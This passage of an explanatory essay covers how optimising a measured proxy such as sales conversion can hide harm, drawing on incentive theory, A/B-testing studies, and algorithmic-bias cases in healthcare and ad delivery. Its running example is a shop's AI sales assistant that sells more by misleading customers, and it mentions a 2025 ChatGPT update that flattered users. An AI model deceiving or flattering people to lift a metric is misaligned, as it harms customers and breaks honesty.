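Developers already limit optimisation by stopping training early or penalising a model for moving too far from the version they started with. Marklund and colleagues discuss both methods. Developers can't use Goldilocks' law to decide when to stop, because it establishes only that a good stopping point exists for some objective. With either method, they also give up part of what a stronger system could have achieved.

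If the shop runs a hundred A/B tests and keeps the better seller each time, the effect accumulates, even though no single decision looks extreme. Kohavi and colleagues reported a high failure rate for new search engine ideas. We would expect this if improvements that harm no other quality were running out, but it doesn't show that the successful ideas made another quality worse.

### When weaker incentives work better

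Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an employer who wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure only some of them. The worker earns a fixed wage plus a commission on measured performance, and chooses how to divide their effort. Earlier models mostly dealt with how to make someone work hard enough at a single task. With several tasks, a commission also draws attention away from whatever the employer doesn't reward, which gives the employer a reason to limit it.

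One of their examples was a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores, which capture basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking. If the employer can measure the first task exactly and the second not at all, and the worker does some of both, the best commission on the first is

*α* = *B*₁ − *B*₂ × (*C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂)

Here *B*₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and *B*₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. The fraction comes from the worker's costs of effort and is how much effort on the unmeasured task is displaced by one more unit of effort on the measured task.

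The shop might also employ human sales staff, for whom an extra hour of selling is worth $40 and an extra hour of careful advice $30. If each hour of selling displaces half an hour of advice, the best commission is 40 − 30 × 0.5, or $25 per hour of selling. If each hour of selling instead brings an extra half hour of advice, the best commission rises to $55. If each hour of selling displaces a full hour of advice worth $50, the formula gives −$10. The shop would then do better with no commission than with a positive one, even though selling is valuable and easy to measure.

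In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) concludes that an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it directly, using whatever poor measure is available, or by reducing the rewards for competing tasks. The second approach matters most when tasks compete strongly and the important one is hard to measure. Economists call these reduced rewards "low-powered incentives".

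Holmstrom and Milgrom proved an extreme version of this for a builder renovating a home. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without some of these unmeasured qualities. The builder will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and doesn't mind how it is divided. Under a fixed wage, the homeowner can ask for a sensible balance. Any bonus for finishing on time, however small, gives the builder a reason to spend every hour on that and neglect everything else. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the builder doesn't mind financial risk. The result is this extreme because the model assumes that attention is perfectly interchangeable between tasks. If attention were less interchangeable, a small bonus might do more good than harm.

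Some business practices fit the theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research showing that electronics companies tended to employ their own salespeople where individual sales were hard to measure and to use independent representatives elsewhere. Fast-food franchisees paid at most 10% of their sales in royalties, while managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. Franchisees own the long-term value of their business, so they have a reason to protect it that a manager on commission would lack. This evidence shows that companies choose contracts roughly as the model predicts, but it doesn't measure how much quality suffers when they choose badly.

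For the shop, weaker incentives could mean tying less of the product team's pay to the conversion rate, or training the assistant less intensively on sales. Either would help only if something else still encouraged honest advice. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that workers will do some unmeasured work without a bonus, but a language model will do so only if its earlier training or its instructions lead it to.

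Another option in their model is to split the work, giving one person the easily measured tasks with strong incentives and another person the hard-to-measure tasks. The shop could have a separate system without a sales target answer questions about warranties and returns. But Holmstrom and Milgrom note that some tasks can't be separated, since a worker paid by the piece can always work faster by taking less care. Sales replies have the same problem, because a single sentence about a jacket can both sell it and mislead the buyer.

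## How an experiment can show a gain and miss the harm

If the shop's new assistant sells more by misleading people, an A/B test can run perfectly and still miss the damage. The test compares what real customers do in two groups, so it can only detect damage that appears as a difference between them. The test may not measure the damage, or the damage may be too rare to distinguish from chance. It may arrive after the test has ended, or affect people who weren't part of the test. It may also build up over many launches, each of which did too little harm to detect.

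### Harm that nobody counts

Even a large company can miss a harm because it doesn't measure it. An unmeasured harm contributed to OpenAI's release in 2025 of a ChatGPT update that flattered its users.

Unmeasured harm can raise the metrics a team tracks. Dmitriev and colleagues describe a test on Microsoft's MSN home page in which a button that had opened the Outlook website instead opened the mail program on the user's computer. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, and clicks on the button beside it by 27%. But measures of satisfaction and return visits didn't change, and the extra clicks shrank day by day. The researchers believe that people kept clicking because the button no longer did what they expected, then tried the one beside it to see whether it was broken too. Microsoft stopped the test early. In the Windows Store, views of one type of page rose by 10% because the pages were blank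 and people kept trying to open them.

Implausibly large gains like these prompt people to investigate. But Dmitriev and colleagues note that people are usually less suspicious of surprising good news than of surprising bad news. The shop's 5% rise in sales isn't surprising, so it is even less likely to be investigated.

### Harm that is too rare

Suppose the shop does count serious complaints. Whether its test can detect a rise depends on statistical power, the probability that a test finds a significant difference when a real one of a given size exists. For 5% significance and 80% power, the number of visitors needed for each version is approximately

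*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates under the old and new versions. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power.

| True change | Visitors needed per version | Chance of detection with 160,000 per version |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion rises from 4.0% to 4.2% | 154,000 | 81% |
| Complaints double from 1 to 2 per 10,000 | 235,000 | 64% |
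| Complaints rise by half, to 1.5 per 10,000 | 785,000 | 24% |
| Complaints rise by 20%, to 1.2 per 10,000 | 4.3 million | 8% |

The shop's test is large enough to measure purchases, but it would miss a doubling of complaints about one time in three. It would nearly always miss a 20% rise, about 19 complaints instead of 16, because chance alone commonly moves such a count by 4. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting that rise, the shop would need 27 times as many visitors. At its current traffic, the test would last between six months and a year.

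When an event is rare, the formula simplifies to roughly *n* = 7.85 × (2 + *r*) / (*p*₁*r*²), where *r* is the relative rise. Detecting the same relative rise in a harm that is ten times rarer therefore takes ten times as many visitors. This is a problem because the worst harms are often the rarest.

Teams can easily mistake a result that isn't significant for evidence of safety. If both assistants drew 16 complaints, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from 11 fewer to 11 more, so the new assistant might still be causing about 70% more complaints. Dmitriev and colleagues report the same problem with a much more common event. In one MSN test, page views per user rose by 0.5%, which would matter to a business of that size, but the result wasn't significant. The team then found that a change had to be at least 7.8% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Dmitriev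 and colleagues recommend at least 80% power for guardrail metrics as well as for measures of success. A team that sets the size of its test by purchases alone won't have that much power for complaints.

The shop can instead count something that happens earlier and more often than the harm itself, such as false claims by the assistant. If the old assistant makes a false claim in 1% of its chats, the shop can detect a 20% rise with about 43,000 chats per version. But somebody has to check those chats, and a false claim is only a proxy for a harmed customer.

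Harm that is common but slight is just as hard to detect. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports the views of 18 workshop participants, including staff from seven large online platforms. In their view, changing how a platform ranks posts can alter how many users report experiences such as harassment, but it seldom changes users' well-being, satisfaction or political polarisation enough for a typical experiment to measure.

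### Harm that arrives after the test

A customer finds out that a jacket isn't waterproof the next time it rains, and that it has no warranty when the zip breaks a year later. The shop will have chosen its assistant long before then.

Google had a milder version of this problem with adverts. Showing more adverts beside search results can bring in more money at first, but people who keep seeing poor ones learn to ignore adverts in general, which is called ads blindness. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain how Google measured it in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. Running an A/B test for months and tracking the gap between the two groups didn't work, because the seasons and other updates to the system altered the immediate effect of the adverts, and even small alterations could hide the slow change in habits.

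Google solved this by adding a "post-period" to the experiment. For months, one group saw the changed adverts and the other saw the usual ones. In the post-period, Google treated both groups identically, so any remaining difference in how readily they clicked had to come from their earlier experience.

This design gives no answer until the end, so the team ran a second experiment alongside it. Each day, they showed the changed adverts to a new random set of browsers, which had received the usual adverts on almost all other days. They compared this set with browsers that had received the changed adverts throughout. Both sets received the same adverts that day and differed only in what they had been shown before.

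Hohnhold and colleagues plotted the results for 10 changes to the number and ranking of adverts. People's willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve, quickly at first and then more slowly. In their conference paper *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the team attributed these shifts to the quality of the adverts that people had already seen or clicked. Good adverts made people more willing to click, and bad ones made them less willing. Google changed its advert ranking in 2011 to allow for this, and over two years it cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about half. The team reported that the cut was good for both users and the business. Each study took about three months, so the team had very few results for building a predictive model.

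A three-month experiment can be too short to show the full harm. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) followed almost 35 million listeners to the internet radio service Pandora for 21 months from 2014. Nine groups heard different numbers of adverts, averaging from 2.7 to 5.0 an hour. Each extra advert per hour eventually cut listening time by 2.1%, mostly because people listened on fewer days or stopped listening altogether. The effect grew for about a year and settled after 12 to 15 months. A one-month test would have found about a third of it. In another experiment on more than seven million Pandora users (Goli, Reiley and Zhang, 2025), listening again took over a year to stabilise.

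Sometimes the early result is even the opposite of the long-term one. Cunningham and colleagues recount how Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of its usual quality rules, such as those against clickbait. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, viewing time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but had more than recovered after three months.

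Delay also worsens the problem of statistical power. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, August 2026), a review of industry practice, reports that a change to a social media feed can take about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the effect follows an exponential curve like Google's, it will have reached only 15% of its final size by the end of a seven-day test. Detecting an effect that small takes about 45 times as many users as detecting the full one.

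### Harm to people outside the comparison

An A/B test estimates the effect of a launch by assuming that one person's version doesn't affect anyone else. In a shop with limited stock, that can easily be false. Suppose the new assistant leads one visitor to buy the last jacket, which a visitor with the old assistant would otherwise have bought. The difference between the groups shifts by two purchases in favour of the new assistant, but the shop sells the same number of jackets as it would have without it.

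Airbnb measured how much this spillover matters by running two kinds of experiment at once. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which Airbnb charged some hosts higher fees. The researchers sorted homes into clusters of similar listings that might compete for the same guests. In a quarter of the clusters, they assigned the fee to each home separately. In the rest, they assigned the same fee to every home in a cluster.

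With the home-by-home method, the higher fee appeared to reduce bookings by 0.345 per listing. The estimated loss was about 20% smaller when whole clusters received the same fee. This is consistent with some guests merely moving from homes with the higher fee to similar homes without it. Holtz and colleagues cite earlier work in which ordinary marketplace experiments overstated effects by up to 100%.

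Spillovers can also hide harm. In a social network, a change that makes one person ruder affects their friends, including friends in the control group. Both groups get worse, so the difference between them understates the harm. Something similar could happen in the shop if the new assistant favoured products with exaggerated descriptions. Sellers would have a reason to exaggerate, and visitors using either assistant would read the same descriptions. Complaints might rise equally in both groups, and the test would show no difference.

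Some of the people affected aren't in either group. Honest sellers may lose trade to those who exaggerate, and the shop won't find out by comparing the two groups of visitors. Hohnhold and colleagues acknowledge that Google's user experiments can't capture effects on advertisers or on the websites that carry adverts. Cunningham and colleagues make a similar point about platforms' long-running experiments with chronological feeds, which measured effects on people reading posts but not on people writing them.

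Assigning versions to whole clusters reduces the bias from spillovers, but it also greatly reduces statistical power, which makes rare harms even harder to detect.

### Small losses that add up

Suppose the shop launches 50 changes over a few years, and each raises the rate of serious complaints by 0.5%. The combined increase is

1.005⁵⁰ = 1.28

so complaints end up 28% higher, at 1.28 per 10,000 visitors. No feasible test could have caught any one of these changes, because detecting a 0.5% rise from 1 in 10,000 takes about 6.3 billion visitors per version. Even for purchases, which are 400 times as common, a change of that relative size takes about 15 million.

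Fifty launches isn't many for a company that runs thousands of experiments a year. But the calculation assumes that every launch changes complaints in the same direction. If each launch were equally likely to raise or lower complaints by 0.5%, the changes would mostly cancel out, and the total after 50 launches would typically be within about 4% of where it started. For the harm to grow large, something has to push complaints up consistently, and choosing changes by a metric that the harmful behaviour improves would do that. If exaggeration increases sales, the assistants that win experiments will tend to be the ones that exaggerate slightly more.

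The accumulated harm is far easier to detect than its parts. The shop could detect the 28% rise by comparing the original assistant with the fiftieth, using about 2.2 million visitors per version. But it would have to keep the original running, and the usual practice is to test each new version against the one just before it.

### Why launched gains are overestimated

Small harms go unnoticed, and gains tend to look larger than they are. Statisticians call this overestimation the winner's curse, a form of the regressional failure described earlier in which the error is sampling noise.

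If the true effect of the shop's new assistant were a rise of 0.1 percentage points, half of what the shop measured, a test with 160,000 visitors per version would find a significant gain only about 30% of the time. The measured gain in those cases would average 0.18 points, because smaller estimates would not have been significant. If the true effect were 0.2 points, the significant estimates would average 0.22 points, a much smaller exaggeration, because the winner's curse is weaker when a test has more power.

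Bing routinely repeats experiments to check whether an apparent gain is real. Very few experiments improve any of Bing's main measures of success, but Dmitriev and colleagues describe one that appeared to, with a p-value of 0.029. When the team repeated it with twice as many users, the measure showed no significant change.

The total exaggeration can be very large. In *Overcoming the Winner's Curse*, Kessler took the changes that met a standard launch rule in Amazon's 2023 tests and added up their measured effects on one user engagement metric. He then scaled down each result according to how noisy it was, much like the correction for the best of 1,000 assistants, and the total fell by nearly 60%. For one product group, only a fifth of the apparent gain remained, so a company that relies on uncorrected results can also misjudge which teams deserve more money. The 60% figure is an estimate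 for one company in one year, and it assumes that true effects follow a bell curve and that the changes don't interact with each other.

No single correction suits every purpose. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) compared several corrections in simulations. The uncorrected estimate did best when the versions differed greatly, but when they were nearly equal, it was better to choose the winner with one part of the data and estimate its value with another. Corrections also tend to make an estimate less precise, so a manager who removes the bias may no longer be able to tell whether the new version beats the old one.

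The same selection makes harms look smaller than they are. Suppose the shop refuses to launch any assistant that significantly increases complaints. About a third of the assistants that truly double complaints would still pass, because they happened to draw fewer complaints than usual during the test week. On average, these would appear to cause about 9 extra complaints among 160,000 visitors, when the real figure is 16. A manager deciding whether to launch one would be weighing this understated harm against an inflated benefit.

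### What companies know about long-term effects

Published examples may make delayed harm seem more common than it is, because a result that reverses makes a better story. Most of the 26 experts behind Sigerson and colleagues' review, who came from 15 online platforms and four universities, held this view. The group also largely agreed that short-term and long-term effects usually have the same sign. The review cites a 2012 paper in which Microsoft researchers couldn't find a single experiment where a significant result in one direction later became significant in the other.

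The experts identified some exceptions. Reversals are more likely when a company changes the quality or relevance of its content, charges players aggressively in a game, or runs certain kinds of price experiments. An assistant that misleads customers would probably be another exception, since it also trades quality for quick revenue.

The evidence for the general rule also has gaps. Sigerson and colleagues say that systematic public evidence is scarce, and that companies tend to reserve long experiments for their most important changes. Teams usually, and rightly, stop a test early if the results are obviously bad, so companies know less about how harmful changes develop than about how successful ones do.

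Since few decisions can wait a year, companies use surrogate measures, which predict long-term outcomes from short-term data. The simplest is what the review calls an autosurrogate, which is the short-term effect on the same metric, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor. If the shop cares about purchases over six months, its autosurrogate is the effect on purchases in the first week. The experts found this hard to improve on, except for metrics with no sensible short-term version, such as holiday bookings that people make once a year.

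Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, checked how well surrogates work at the video service Netflix. They used the first 14 days of each test to predict the average result over 63 days. The prediction and the full result led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. Of the changes that the prediction favoured launching, 79% also passed on the full result, and none turned out to be significantly harmful. Of all the changes that passed on the full result, the prediction had favoured 65%.

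These are good results for a company that wants to decide quickly, but they look better than they are for several reasons. About 79% of the full results showed no significant effect, so always predicting "no effect" would have matched them just as often. The 63-day average also includes the 14 days used to predict it. And two months is short compared with the year or more that Pandora's listeners took to settle.

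Companies can build more elaborate surrogates from ordinary records of user activity, but the resulting predictions can easily be wrong. Someone with a lot of free time will be active both this week and next year, so the two are correlated even if raising this week's activity does nothing for next year's. Goli and colleagues tried several methods of this kind on Pandora's data, and some got the direction of an effect wrong. According to Sigerson and colleagues, the uncertainty ranges around such predictions also tend to be too narrow because they leave out the chance that the model is wrong.

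Goodhart's law can also apply to surrogates. One expert at the workshop described a company that notices that people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. If the company then sends everyone a notification every seven days, day-7 activity will rise, but it may no longer predict day-60 activity. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment, even if a company can run only a few to check its surrogates.

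### What pooled experiments and long holdouts still miss

Large companies can address much of this problem because they have enough users to detect rarer events and can pool the results of many similar experiments. If the shop ran 27 tests of its usual size on 27 assistants, each a little pushier than the last, the combined data would cover 4.3 million visitors per version. That would be enough to detect an average rise of 20% in complaints, which no single test could reliably find. The changes have to be similar, or the average may hide a harmful type of change.

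Companies can also keep a holdout group, a random set of users who don't receive changes for months or years. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* explains that platforms use these groups to measure the combined effect of many experiments over time. Facebook has kept a random 0.5% of its users free of adverts since 2013. In 2022, researchers surveyed more than 53,000 users with and without adverts and found no statistically detectable difference in how much the two groups valued Facebook.

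Holdouts are well suited to detecting accumulated harm. A platform with 100 million users could withhold new launches from 1% of them and compare that million with everyone else. The comparison would be just enough to detect the 28% rise in complaints from 50 small launches. It wouldn't show which launches were responsible, and the review by Sigerson and colleagues doesn't cover methods for estimating the combined effect of many changes.

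A larger sample helps much less with extremely rare events. For a harm that affects one user in a million, detecting a 20% rise would take more than 400 million users per version. A holdout also doesn't prevent spillovers, because its members still buy from the same sellers and read posts by people who have the new version. If a change makes people throughout the marketplace less honest, it harms the holdout group too.

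A longer test also won't reveal a harm that nobody has chosen to measure. The long-term outcomes in Sigerson and colleagues' review are mainly business outcomes, such as how many people still use a service after six months. These will reveal harm that eventually drives people away, as too many adverts did at Pandora, but not harm that customers never notice or a harmful habit that keeps them coming back.

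Even when a holdout works as intended, the result comes after the company has released the change to almost everyone. In the 100-million-user example, the platform would learn about the extra complaints after it had already exposed 99 million people to the change.

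## When the average improves and a group loses

Some harms are large enough to detect within a week, but a company misses them because it looks only at the average. Suppose the shop's new assistant writes in a chatty style full of idioms. The four fifths of visitors who are using their first language like the style, but the rest, who are using a second language, find it harder to follow.

| Visitors | Number per version | Buyers, old assistant | Buyers, new assistant | Conversion rate |
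|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-language | 128,000 | 5,120 | 5,632 | 4.0% to 4.4% |
| Second-language | 32,000 | 1,280 | 1,088 | 4.0% to 3.4% |
| All | 160,000 | 6,400 | 6,720 | 4.0% to 4.2% |

The overall result is the same 4.2% as before, although purchases by second-language visitors have fallen by 15%. The average effect is each group's effect multiplied by its share of visitors:

0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × (−0.6) = 0.2 percentage points

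An average hides a group's loss more easily when the group is small. If second-language speakers made up only 1% of visitors, the new assistant could stop all their purchases, and a rise of 0.24 percentage points among everyone else would still bring the overall rate to 4.2%.

The shop wouldn't need a bigger test to detect the fall among second-language visitors. The fall is about four standard errors, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The shop should also test whether the effects in the two groups differ, because a significant result in only one group doesn't establish a difference. Here the effects differ by 1.0 percentage point, which is nearly six standard errors.

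### Unequal effects, unequal errors and unequal proxies

The shop's problem is an unequal effect, in which a change helps one group and harms another. A product can also make unequal errors without anyone changing it. If the old assistant makes a false claim in 1% of chats overall, a sample might show a rate of 0.5% for first-language customers and 3% for second-language customers.

A proxy whose meaning differs between groups is harder to notice. Suppose that one in ten misled first-language customers complains, but only one in twenty misled second-language customers does, because complaining in a second language takes more effort. If the two groups had equal complaint rates, splitting the rate by group would make the assistant look fair even though it misled second-language customers twice as often. To detect this, the shop would have to compare complaints with a more direct measure of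 harm, such as false claims in the chats.

The conversion rate has the same weakness. A fall in purchases is bad for customers who wanted to buy but couldn't understand the assistant, though it might be good for those the old assistant had misled.

### A health score that predicted cost

The best-documented case of a proxy that means different things for different groups comes from American healthcare. Hospitals and insurers use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used algorithm with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients with risk scores in the top 3% qualified for the hospital's programme automatically.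 The hospital referred others above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same score. At the score for automatic entry, they had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The algorithm didn't use race as an input. The disparity arose because it predicted the next year's medical costs as a proxy for medical need, and care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and doctors' biases.

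An auditor who compared the scores only with costs would have found little wrong. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, but groups with similar costs can need different amounts of care.

To estimate the consequences, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. Among patients who qualified automatically, the Black share rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers measured need by the number of chronic illnesses. The simulation doesn't show how much anyone's health would have improved, because the sickest patients don't necessarily benefit most from extra care.

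They also trained three new algorithms in the same way on the same kind of data, changing only the outcome each one predicted. The table describes the patients each algorithm placed in the top 3%.

| Outcome the algorithm predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
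| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three were reasonable predictors, but the choice among them nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group. Doctors' judgement corrected little of the original problem. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black, while random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced a group that was 18.3% Black.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Predicting a mixture of health and cost reduced that excess by 84%, to 7,758. The improvement came from a better proxy, not a new statistical technique. The original harm did not require anyone to game costs or push them up, because costs had never measured need equally well in both groups.

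### How advert delivery separates audiences

When an advertiser asks to reach everyone, the platform still decides who sees the advert. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) studied how Facebook makes that decision. The researchers spent over $8,500 on Facebook adverts. They advertised eleven kinds of job to the same audience, at the same time and with the same bidding strategy, and asked Facebook to optimise for clicks. Facebook didn't report the race of the people who saw an advert, so the researchers built their audiences from public voter records.

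Their lumberjack adverts reached an audience that was over 90% male and over 70% white, while their janitor adverts reached one that was over 65% female and over 75% Black. The audience for housing adverts in North Carolina ranged from about 51% Black to over 72% Black, depending on the property. Rival advertisers' bids can't explain these differences, because the adverts in each set were competing for the same users at the same time.

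Facebook was almost certainly classifying the images automatically and predicting who would be interested, not just learning from who clicked. The researchers tested this by making stereotypically masculine and feminine pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square but software could still read the image. When they targeted all US users, the audience was about 60% men for the invisible masculine pictures and about 45% men for the invisible feminine ones, much like the visible versions. People couldn't see any difference between the invisible pictures, so their reactions can't explain the gap.

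Price can have a similar effect. *Algorithmic Bias?* (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2019) reports on a Facebook advert for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, which ran in 191 countries and was aimed at men and women alike. Facebook showed it about 2.5 million times to men and 2.0 million times to women. The gap was widest at ages 35 to 44, where Facebook showed it 45% more times to men than to women.

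Women clicked on 0.167% of the adverts they saw, compared with 0.131% for men, so a lack of interest doesn't explain why fewer women saw the advert. Nor was the gap in views clearly related to women's education or employment in each country. Lambrecht and Tucker instead suggest that cost explains it. Facebook recommended bidding about 5 cents more per click to reach women, and the premium was largest for those aged 25 to 44. At one online retailer, women who clicked on its adverts were more likely than men to put something in their basket, which may be why shops would outbid a careers website to reach them. An algorithm that buys the cheapest views will then favour men, even if nobody wants it to.

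The cost explanation is plausible but not proven, because the researchers couldn't see the auctions, tested only one advert and didn't randomise its delivery. A similar campaign also reached more men than women on Google, Instagram and Twitter. On Instagram, where about one view in seven went to a woman, men were more likely to click, so predicted interest may have added to the effect of price.

These studies describe adverts the researchers ran several years ago, not job adverts in general or how Facebook delivers adverts today. Ali and colleagues don't treat every difference in audience as wrong. Showing a cosmetics advert mostly to women does little harm, but someone who never sees a job or a flat advertised can't apply for it.

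### What Meta changed

The U.S. Department of Justice sued Facebook's parent company, Meta, in June 2022 and announced a settlement the same day. The department alleged that Meta had discriminated in housing advertising by race, sex and other characteristics that the Fair Housing Act protects, partly through the algorithms that chose who saw the adverts.

The department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., fka Facebook, Inc*, lists the terms. Meta stopped using its Special Ad Audience tool for housing adverts, which IoT World Today describes as a way to target people who resembled an existing audience. It agreed not to offer housing advertisers targeting options that directly describe or relate to protected characteristics. It also paid a civil penalty of $115,054, then the maximum under the Act.

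The largest change was to delivery. Meta built a Variance Reduction System to narrow the gap, by sex and estimated race or ethnicity, between the people eligible to see a housing advert and those who actually see it. For example, if women make up half of the eligible audience but only 40% of the actual one, the system should raise their share towards half. Restrictions on targeting do not address this gap, since Ali and colleagues found uneven delivery even when they targeted everyone equally. But if the eligible audience is unbalanced, matching it will preserve the imbalance.

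Meta launched the system in January 2023 and planned to extend it to adverts for jobs and credit, according to Inman's *Facebook announces new system to avoid housing ad discrimination* (2023). Marketing Dive reported that an outside firm, Guidehouse, would check compliance and the court would settle any disputes. The Department of Justice said the agreed targets would keep Meta under court oversight through June 27, 2026. That date has passed, but it is unclear whether Meta met its targets throughout or still runs the system.

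### Measuring inequality inside an A/B test

The measure of inequality that Saint-Jacques and colleagues added to LinkedIn's A/B tests, which needs no list of groups, is the Atkinson index. Economists use it to compare how unequal incomes are in different countries. For *n* users with values *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, such as each person's number of visits, the index is

*A* = 1 − [ (1/*n*) Σ *x*ᵢ^(1 − *ε*) ]^(1/(1 − *ε*)) / [ (1/*n*) Σ *x*ᵢ ]

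where *ε* (epsilon) is a number other than 1 that expresses how much the decision-maker dislikes inequality. The index is 0 when everyone has the same value and rises as values become more unequal.

Suppose half of a website's users visit once a week and the other half visit nine times a week, and let *ε* be 0.5. The average number of visits is 5. The top of the fraction is the square of the average square root, which is ((1 + 3)/2)², or 4. The index is therefore 1 − 4/5, or 0.2. Someone with this value of *ε* would consider 20% fewer visits just as good if everyone visited equally often.

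To choose *ε*, LinkedIn's researchers proposed asking managers to imagine a website with a million weekly sessions, 95% of them from the more active half of its users. The managers then give the lowest weekly total they would accept to bring that share down to 70%. A manager who answers about 750,000 has an *ε* of roughly 0.5.

In an A/B test, the company calculates the index for each version and checks whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. If the new version raises the index by 0.01, a manager with that *ε* would rather lose about 1% of sessions than launch the change. LinkedIn applied the method to thousands of experiments over more than a year, and each month a team met the owners of the most unequal ones. They often found that changes with no average effect had affected some users. One feature promotion appeared harmless on average but increased inequality in engagement,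 and LinkedIn eventually cancelled it.

The researchers also found changes that reduced inequality. Faster pages particularly helped the least active members, who may have had slower phones and connections. Notifying members quickly about new jobs helped people with weak professional networks, who were less likely to hear about vacancies from friends. LinkedIn disguised the published size of that effect for confidentiality, so readers can rely only on its direction.

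An inequality index can fall when the most active users lose something and nobody else gains. Bundling notifications reduced inequality at LinkedIn mainly by affecting its most engaged members. The change may have been welcome, but nobody could tell from the index alone whether it had simply made the product worse for them. A company therefore needs to read the index alongside the average. It also has to consider people outside the test, since a feature offered only to fairly active members can make them more equal to one another while leaving inactive members further behind.

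A more basic problem is that the index can't detect a gap between groups when the shop applies it to its headline metric. Each visitor scores either 0 or 1, and taking the square root of either number leaves it unchanged. With *ε* at 0.5, the formula therefore reduces to 1 minus the overall conversion rate, and the index falls from 0.960 to 0.958. The shop would conclude that inequality had fallen slightly, and it would get the same result if both groups had converted at 4.2%. The index is better suited to counts, such as purchases per customer over a year. The shop could instead calculate it from the two groups' conversion rates, but then it would need to know which group each visitor belonged to.

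### Finding segments where a proxy misleads

Amudala (2026), in *PROXIMA*, proposes checking a proxy against past experiments before relying on it, including how it behaves in different segments of users. The method gives each proxy a reliability score between 0 and 1:

*R* = 0.6*C* + 0.2*D* + 0.2(1 − *F*)

*C* is the correlation between the proxy's effects and the long-term effects across experiments, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. *D* is the share of experiments in which the two effects go in the same direction. *F*, the fragility rate, is the share of segments in which the proxy moves in the opposite direction to the long-term outcome for all users. If most of the shop's past changes helped it in the long run but regularly reduced early purchases by second-language customers, PROXIMA would flag those customers as a fragile segment.

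Amudala tested the method on 50 simulated experiments with advertising data and 30 with data from a short-video platform. The fragility rate was 13% for advertising and 68% for video. Even so, the best proxies led to the same launch decision as the long-term outcome in every advertising experiment and in 29 of the 30 video ones.

Despite that accuracy, the test doesn't show that PROXIMA improves launch decisions. The long-term effect was positive in all 50 advertising experiments and in 29 of the video ones, so a team that launched everything would have done equally well. Choosing proxies by correlation alone also led to the same decisions. Any value PROXIMA has must therefore come from the segments it flags.

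The definition of a fragile segment is also a poor fit for fairness, because it compares a segment's proxy with the long-term effect on everyone. Suppose second-language customers buy more this week because they misunderstand the assistant, then stop using the shop. If the change benefits customers overall, the segment's proxy and the overall outcome both rise, so PROXIMA doesn't flag the segment. If those customers instead buy less now and are worse off later, PROXIMA flags them even though their proxy correctly predicts the harm. Amudala chose this definition because a team has to make one launch decision for everyone. Comparing each segment's proxy with that segment's own long-term outcome would be a better way to find groups for which the proxy is misleading. Amudala hasn't tried the method on demographic groups, but lists this as future work.

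### False alarms, missing data and conflicting measures

A team that tests enough groups will eventually find one that appears to lose. If a change has no effect on anyone and the shop tests 20 separate groups at the usual 5% level, it has a 64% chance of at least one statistically significant result and a 40% chance of at least one statistically significant loss. PROXIMA doesn't correct for this, so some of its fragile segments are probably noise.

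The simplest correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of groups, which gives 0.25% for 20 groups. The loss among the shop's second-language visitors would still be significant, with a p-value of about 0.00006. But the stricter threshold makes smaller losses harder to detect. If each of the 20 groups had 8,000 visitors per version, a group's conversion rate would have to fall by about 1.1 percentage points, which is more than a quarter of its purchases, for the shop to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the drop.

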